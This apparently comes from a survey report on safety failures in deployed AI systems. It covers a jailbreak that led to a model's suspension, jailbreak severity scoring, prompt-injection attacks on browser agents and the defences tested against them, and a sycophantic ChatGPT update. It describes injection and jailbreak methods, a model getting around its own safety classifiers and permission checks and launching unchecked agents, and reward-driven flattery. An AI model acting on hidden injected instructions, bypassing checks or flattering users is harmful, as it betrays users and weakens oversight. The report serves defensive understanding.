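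Anthropic's first statement mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June the company added that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. That made the report more serious than the first statement had suggested, since working exploit code is closer to an attack than a description of a bug is.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If these findings are right, the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

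But the comparison covers only those outputs. A government might worry more about someone using the same prompt on harder code, where Fable 5 could find flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the model's unique skills, but its post describes no test on harder code. The government had some reason to be cautious about the underlying model. Techzine cites a claim that the US National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. Techzine still judged the bypass minor and the government's response excessive, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics.

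Anthropic also argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying that standard everywhere would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. The UK institute's later success against GPT-5.6 Sol supports this argument. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

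Export controls restrict who may receive a product, so they were also a poor fit for a fault in what the classifier let through. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by excluding its own foreign engineers while leaving the bypass open to American criminals.

During the suspension, senior Anthropic staff, including its head of safeguards, were meeting Commerce Department officials, according to an Axios report relayed by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. Axios mentioned making the models impossible to jailbreak as one way to end the suspension, but noted that this might not be possible. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. Fable 5 returned the next day, after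 almost three weeks offline.

### What the new classifier fixed

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report, using the same general approach as the earlier classifiers. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and any answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

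The company did not publish how many attempts that figure was based on or how much they varied. The figure also applies only to the reported technique. As with the retrained filters of 2024, success against a familiar attack is weak evidence of success against other ways of disguising the same request.

The fallback further limits the value of the repair, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the code that Amazon's researchers used, the repair therefore mainly changed which model answered. It would matter more for harder code, where Fable 5 might find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 could not.

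The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, also examined the safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a general judgement, reported by the company under test. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner, claims that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not attribute that figure to CAISI.

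In late July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, announced independent test results for four leading models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, and ran them against each model. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, including cybersecurity.

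FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200 on the search. It found 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5, where a working one cost roughly $58, and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where one cost roughly $278. FAR.AI deliberately used basic attacks. The UK institute did find universal jailbreaks for Sol using stronger methods, and such methods may also work on Fable 5.

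Anthropic said that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more often. Amazon's technique was hard to block without flagging harmless requests too, because programmers often ask models to fix code.

Anthropic acknowledged that users had complained about excessive blocking even before the suspension. The Resilient Cyber article reports similar frustration among security practitioners. When its writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks while preparing the article, a classifier switched him to Opus 4.8.

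In early July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. It divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; stealing data; sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
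| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; secure coding; fixing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow |

The search for vulnerabilities appears in two rows of the table, and which row applies depends on what other models can find. The wording of a request is often not enough to decide, because "find the flaws in this file" could refer to obvious flaws or very subtle ones. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Amazon's technique fell in this uncertain area, which helps explain why Anthropic considered the result routine and the government did not.

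### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed one and said that it was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The model was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic's draft gives each jailbreak a score on four criteria:

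- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill in using language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn or find the technique.

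The scores combine into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

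The rating of the jailbreak in the Amazon report depends almost entirely on the first criterion, capability gain. If weaker models could do everything in the report, capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. If reviewers instead gave it some capability gain because of what the same prompt might find in harder code, breadth would add something to the rating, since the technique had worked on several flaws. Ease of weaponisation would add more, since the prompt seems to need almost no skill.

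Discoverability is harder to score here. Under the draft, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. Amazon's technique arguably fits both descriptions. A common scale would therefore have shown Anthropic and the government where they disagreed, but it would not have settled whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

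Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could detect it, would have scored as severe. The same output today would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw. Because the comparison includes other companies' models, poor safeguards at one developer can lower the score of a jailbreak at another. The score measures only the risk added by one more jailbreak, and the total risk may still be high.

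CNAS suggested rating jailbreaks by different criteria: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how many people could obtain it, and depth. Depth refers to whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, across a longer conversation or throughout an agent's extended task. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for this, although an agent can do far more harm over a long task than a chatbot can in one answer. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and assess each jailbreak, so that the government would not depend on the developer's own tests.

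The Resilient Cyber article raised two further objections. The score does not account for what a jailbroken model can reach in a particular deployment, such as a company's live systems, and a scale maintained by the companies whose products it rates will have trouble winning trust. The article favoured giving the work to an independent security organisation and warned against using the score alone to set priorities. Security teams had done that with CVSS for years, until the US government replaced it as the basis for deadlines for fixing software in federal agencies.

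Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that it is strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum uses nearly the same four criteria as Anthropic, each scored from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity and the other two under likelihood, then combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical.

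Capability gain again matters most, and Amazon's technique would score zero on it if Anthropic's comparison is right. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero score can still be harmful, and that developers should handle such cases through their usual policies and security practices. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

Anthropic planned to use its own scale to decide how quickly to respond to jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that attackers were using to cripple a power grid, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and promised the government earlier access to new models and safeguards so that officials could test both before a broad release.

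### Loosening the biology rules

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised systems at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose to release the model with a crude filter rather than delay it for weeks or months to build a more precise filter.

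On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on the new rules. The company then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

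In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches all the research that Anthropic wants to block, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks affected questions the company now considers acceptable. But Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed, so the effect on security is unknown.

The change mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and doctors and nurses who wanted help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules cannot easily solve that problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon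 may both need to grow the same pathogen. Anthropic planned to check who was asking and give approved researchers wider access.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and looser cybersecurity rules. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), all users can ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as they already could with Opus 5. Finding vulnerabilities was the main behaviour in Amazon's report, and it had contributed to Fable 5's suspension less than three months before Anthropic allowed it in this more capable model. The safeguards were still designed to block the other risky activities blocked in Fable 5, including writing exploits.

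Anthropic reported that its new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. The system card also describes a wider safety margin than before, to allow for the model's greater skill. A wider margin should block more harmless requests, so the two claims seem to conflict.

A change of definition may be part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic described false positives as harmless requests that the classifier blocks. The system card defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request that falls within the margin may not count, because Anthropic blocks it on purpose. The 60% figure therefore cannot show how much less often the safeguards interrupt ordinary users. Anthropic says the safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

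Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of Anthropic's own scale, so less serious jailbreaks may still exist. The underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product improved the results, but companies that use the model with their own system prompts may not get the same benefit.

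In rare cases, the model also got around safeguards on its own. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, Anthropic found that the model had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. In a few other cases, it had launched helper agents without permission checks. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

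Anthropic also began to rely more on checking who its users are. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and the company planned a similar programme for security professionals. ITPro reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a system later in 2026 that lets businesses store data in cloud infrastructure they control, with Anthropic retaining none of it. The company introduced its 30-day retention rule in June to investigate attacks spread over many requests, so the new system will need another way to detect them.

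## Prompt injection against ChatGPT's browser agent

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop users who ask for something harmful, but in a prompt injection the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them when it reads the text for the user.

The danger grew when companies gave models control of a browser. On 21 October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a web browser with ChatGPT built in. In agent mode, the model could view pages, click and type as the user would, including in accounts where the user had signed in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the agent. In the demonstration, an attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for the agent. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office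 reply, it came across the email, treated it as authoritative and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name instead of writing the reply.

Atlas launched with some protections against prompt injection. According to Fortune (2025), users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts, and a "Watch Mode" helped them stay in control on sensitive sites. OpenAI had also built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Within two days of the launch, people were posting successful injections on social media.

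### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Security engineers have faced a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language used for database commands. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

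In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to disregard instructions inside it, but the model learns this as a tendency, and nothing in its design enforces it.

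David C therefore called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he argued that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage when it does. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also warned against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly.

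Making a model more capable doesn't by itself make it resistant to prompt injection. Google DeepMind has attacked successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that the models' general abilities improved dramatically while their resistance to injection did not. Some models that were better at following instructions were even easier to attack, because they also followed injected instructions better.

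OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compares it to online scams. The Decoder called the comparison misleading. One difference is that people vary, while every user of a browser agent may be running the same model, so a text that fools one copy will probably fool many others. But OpenAI can repair all the copies with one update, which nobody can do for people, though how much that helps depends on whether OpenAI finds the attack before attackers do.

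### The Atlas hardening loop

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI described how it searches for new injections and updates the agent against them. Its automated attacker had found a new class of attacks, and the company had just released an update in response. The loop works like this:

1. The attacker, itself an advanced language model, writes a possible injection, such as a malicious email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it meets the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
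3. The attacker uses that record to revise the injection and tries again, several times, before choosing a final version. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker better at this by rewarding successful attacks.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the injected instructions and continue with the user's task, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.
5. Engineers use the same records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards around it.
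6. OpenAI releases the new version to users, and the search continues.

Reinforcement learning suits this search because serious attacks can take many steps. To send money, for example, the agent has to find the right site, fill in a form and confirm the payment, and the attacker may learn only at the end whether the injection worked. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

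OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. When an email fails, it can see which sentence made the agent suspicious, while a real attacker might see only that the email failed. OpenAI can also add to the loop techniques seen in real attacks.

There is little published evidence that the update worked. OpenAI says the updated agent spotted the injection in the resignation demonstration and warned the user, but OpenAI already knew about that attack. The December post does not give the number of attacks found or their success rate before and after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen.

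The post also gives no figures on whether the new agent is worse at ordinary tasks. An agent that ignored everything in an email would be safe from injections there, but it couldn't help a user who asked it to make changes a colleague had requested in one.

### What adversarial training gained for Gemini

Google published much more detail about a similar effort in May 2025. Shi and colleagues set up an automated system that continually attacks past, current and new versions of Gemini. In the main scenario, a user asks the model to summarise an email or a calendar event, and hidden text in it tries to make the model send the user's private data to the attacker. The attacker looks for the text x* that works most often:

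x* = arg max E[A(M(u, d, x), d)], over possible texts x

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data and M is the model. A equals 1 if the model's response calls the function that would send d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over requests and data that the attacker cannot see in advance, so a high score means one text would work against many people. The researchers approximated this average by tuning attacks on invented conversations and testing them on others they had held back.

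Researchers used three methods to find texts that make a model call the function an attacker wants. In TAP, a language model writes many variants of an attack and keeps those that bring the response closest to that function call. In the actor-critic method, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements based on how likely the target was to comply. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps the ones that raise the likelihood of compliance. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

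The researchers then used a fourth method to turn successful attacks into many thousands of variants for training. They paired each variant with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack, then fine-tuned the model on these pairs. They also used reinforcement learning. They included the email function in the training data but left out the calendar function to see whether the defence carried over. The table compares Gemini 2.0 with the trained model, Gemini 2.5, when the attacker tries to steal a passport number. The researchers tuned the attacks separately against each model.

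| Method | Email: 2.0 | Email: 2.5 | Calendar: 2.0 | Calendar: 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google describes the improvement as an average reduction of about 47%. Going by the table, this means 47 percentage points, with the average attack success rate falling from 89% to 42%. But an attacker would not choose a method at random. With the most effective one, the success rate fell by almost half for email and barely changed for the calendar.

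Shi and colleagues at Google also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that if they had tested only these old attacks, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was.

The training did not noticeably harm the model's general performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where users compare answers, which is evidence against the common belief that such training always makes a model worse. However, this kind of leaderboard provides little evidence about whether an agent still acts on legitimate requests in an email.

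Adding a warning to the prompt helped more than the training had. The warning, placed after the untrusted text, told the model not to reveal private information, and it cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against the version of Gemini 2.0 that lacked the training, so the combination worked better than either defence alone. However, a blanket warning interferes when a user wants the model to share their details, for example with an airline. The tests also required only one harmful function call, and the researchers thought the warning might work less well against longer attacks.

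A rate of 6.2% is still high for an attack that takes so little effort to repeat. If 10,000 people's agents read the same malicious invitation, about 620 of them would send out the data. These figures are for the model alone, and the public Gemini products have further safeguards.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Google's experience with old attacks turned out to be common. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. In the original evaluations, attacks had almost never succeeded against most of these defences. The new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

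| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test for injections | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
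| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Prompt Sandwiching shows why the old tests were misleading. This defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Attacks from a standard set of injections succeeded against such prompting defences as little as 1% of the time. The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request did not help, because the model treated the harmful action as part of fulfilling it.

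Attackers bypassed MELON with a different method. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An attacker who knew this could write instructions that applied only in the first run.

The filters failed partly because a well-written injection can look like ordinary office procedure, so blocking such text would also block many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

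More than 500 people also attacked these defences in a competition. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded on every task. A defence that withstands an automated attacker such as OpenAI's may therefore still fail against people.

The researchers deliberately made the tests hard for the defences. They set no tight limit on computing power, and their search had access to a filter's confidence in each decision. An outside attacker on Atlas would have neither the filter's scores nor the agent's reasoning. The percentages also come from different tests, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the defences or predicting how often a commercial product will fail. They do show that a low score on old attacks is weak evidence of security, since almost every defence had a low score on those attacks.

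The results also bear on how to train a model. If L(θ, x) measures how badly a model with weights θ behaves when it reads attack x, training on a fixed collection minimises the average of L over those attacks. The alternative looks for the worst attack on the current model at each stage:

minimise over θ: E[max over x of L(θ, x)]

In image recognition, where researchers have studied this for longer, only the second kind of training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's loop resembles the second kind because its attacker keeps attacking the updated agent. But a company that tests the result with the same attacker will learn little about methods the attacker never tries. Google had this problem too, because it used the same attack methods in training and testing.

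A developer therefore has to let attackers with other methods study each new version and try to beat it. Even if they find no successful attack, one may still exist.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can still defend against prompt injection, because an injection does harm only if the agent can carry it out. David C recommended assuming that a successful attacker gets direct access to every tool the agent can use, and using ordinary program code to limit the agent's actions whatever the model decides. He also cited a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the user's files than the stranger does. Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent much of what people want from an assistant, such as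 reading an invitation and adding it to a private calendar.

A rough calculation shows how much a limit can achieve. Suppose a model follows 94.6% of injections, as Gemini 2.5 did in its worst test, but a separate check stops 99% of attempts to send private data out. If the two are independent, fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, compared with the 6.2% that Google achieved with training and a warning. Attackers will also try to get round the check, but blocking the release of private data is a narrower task than judging whether an email is honest.

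OpenAI moved further in this direction in March 2026 with *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, which explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks that swindlers use on people. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss these attacks, because recognising a well-made injection is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system limits how much the worker can refund.

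In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send something it learned in the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applied the same check to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas.

Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests beyond OpenAI's own network. A stored page may still contain hidden instructions that distort an answer, but the attacker has far fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI released the mode to business, education and healthcare customers in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

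But Lockdown Mode also switches off agent mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. It protects users largely by removing the features that the December loop was supposed to make safer. OpenAI recommends it for a small group, such as executives and security teams. For everyone else, the company labels certain features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them. It plans to remove each label once its safeguards are good enough, and to keep changing which features are labeled.

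### Attacks and updates in 2026

Researchers kept finding ways to attack Atlas. In June 2026, Mascellino reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security firm LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails.

A second firm, Zenity, presented a broader set of attacks in August. It had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, within six weeks of the December post, according to The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter on a page they had prepared. Hidden instructions on the page made the agent open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact. Zenity may have begun testing before the December update, so it is unclear from this result whether the hardening loop had missed this kind of attack.

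Zenity also tested a limit on what Atlas was permitted to do. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports that the researchers got Atlas to add a delivery address to an Amazon account and put a tablet in the shopping cart, but OpenAI's controls stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, which OpenAI's controls did not cover, to buy the tablet. The assistant treated this as a genuine request from the customer. The researchers concluded that AI browsers need more fixed barriers and should rely less on a model's judgement of what is safe.

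Zenity found about 20 flaws across products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The Indian Express reports that Atlas had the most protections of the group, while SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that only Google's Chrome with Gemini performed well. Google was the only company to fix every flaw Zenity reported to it. The others replied that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not think them worth fixing.

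OpenAI said it had released an update earlier in the year to address Zenity's findings, but it gave no success rate for the attack before or after the update. The only success rate in its March post is for a 2025 attack on ChatGPT by email, which worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made one particular request.

By then OpenAI was closing Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users that the browser would stop working on 9 August and that its agent features were moving to ChatGPT and Codex. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI explains what will happen when ChatGPT Atlas shuts down this weekend* pointed out that Atlas would receive no more security updates, but OpenAI said that the improved protections had carried over to the new ChatGPT app.

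After closing Atlas, OpenAI brought similar features to Google Chrome through an extension with about 7 million users, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. With the user's permission, the agent can send messages, fill in forms and act on sites where the user is signed in, such as Gmail and Salesforce. Like Atlas, it therefore reads text from strangers while it has access to private accounts.

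## ChatGPT's updates of 2025 on flattery and on users in distress

An update can make a deployed model less safe even when no attacker is involved. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it a few days later. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

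Researchers had argued over how to measure such changes since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected to the scoring. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. GPT-4 went from nearly always answering "prime" in March to nearly always answering "not prime" in June, which is a change in its default answer more than a loss of skill. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers counted those programs as failures without checking whether the code inside worked. The new format would still have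 caused problems for a business whose software relied on the old one.

### How new rewards encouraged flattery

A sycophantic language model tells users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such a model may exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" to make its answers look better without improving them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

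OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. After fine-tuning it on ideal answers, they used reinforcement learning with several scoring systems at once. The scores cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In simplified form, the total reward is a weighted sum:

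R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n

Each r is one score and each w is its weight. Training makes answers with a high R more likely, so a new score changes the balance among the old ones.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. The update also included fresher training data and better use of memory, the feature that carries details from one conversation to the next, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

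An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan, and a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal. The flattering answer scores 0.4 higher on each of two new signals, and each new signal the developer adds gets a quarter of the total weight. If the developer adds only one, the candid answer still wins by 0.125 (0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4). If the developer adds both, the flattering answer wins by 0.05 (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3). Testing each new signal separately would not have revealed this reversal.

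OpenAI gave no actual weights and did not work out how much each change contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the new version generally did well on them. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and also included questions about suicide and health, but they weren't designed to find a model that was too agreeable.

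OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. The test group seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice would therefore do well in the test too.

Only the expert testers, employees who talk to each new model at length before release, noticed a problem. The company informally calls these conversations "vibe checks". Some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

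A few expert testers felt that something was wrong with the model, but its test results were good. OpenAI released it, mainly because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* accused the company of ignoring its expert testers. The criticism is fair, although the warning was vague, and a company that stopped every update over a similar impression would release very few. OpenAI could have asked the testers to work out what felt wrong before the release.

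### Two repairs

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own data had made the problem clear. The repairs came in two steps:

1. Late on Sunday night, engineers changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm.
2. On Monday 28 April, they began to put the previous version of GPT-4o back. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

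The model still had the tendencies it had learned in training when it ran with the new prompt. Restoring the old weights removed those tendencies, along with any improvements the update had brought. OpenAI published no measurements of how sycophantic the model was before the update, with the new prompt, or after the rollback.

The faulty version was in general use for more than two days before the first repair. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It attributes the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. A person can give an answer a thumbs-up and regret following its advice a month later, so OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and users who have become dependent on the chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

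OpenAI also announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase.
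- OpenAI improves its automated tests and A/B experiments, including its checks against the Model Spec.
- The company announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

### Defining a good answer to someone in distress

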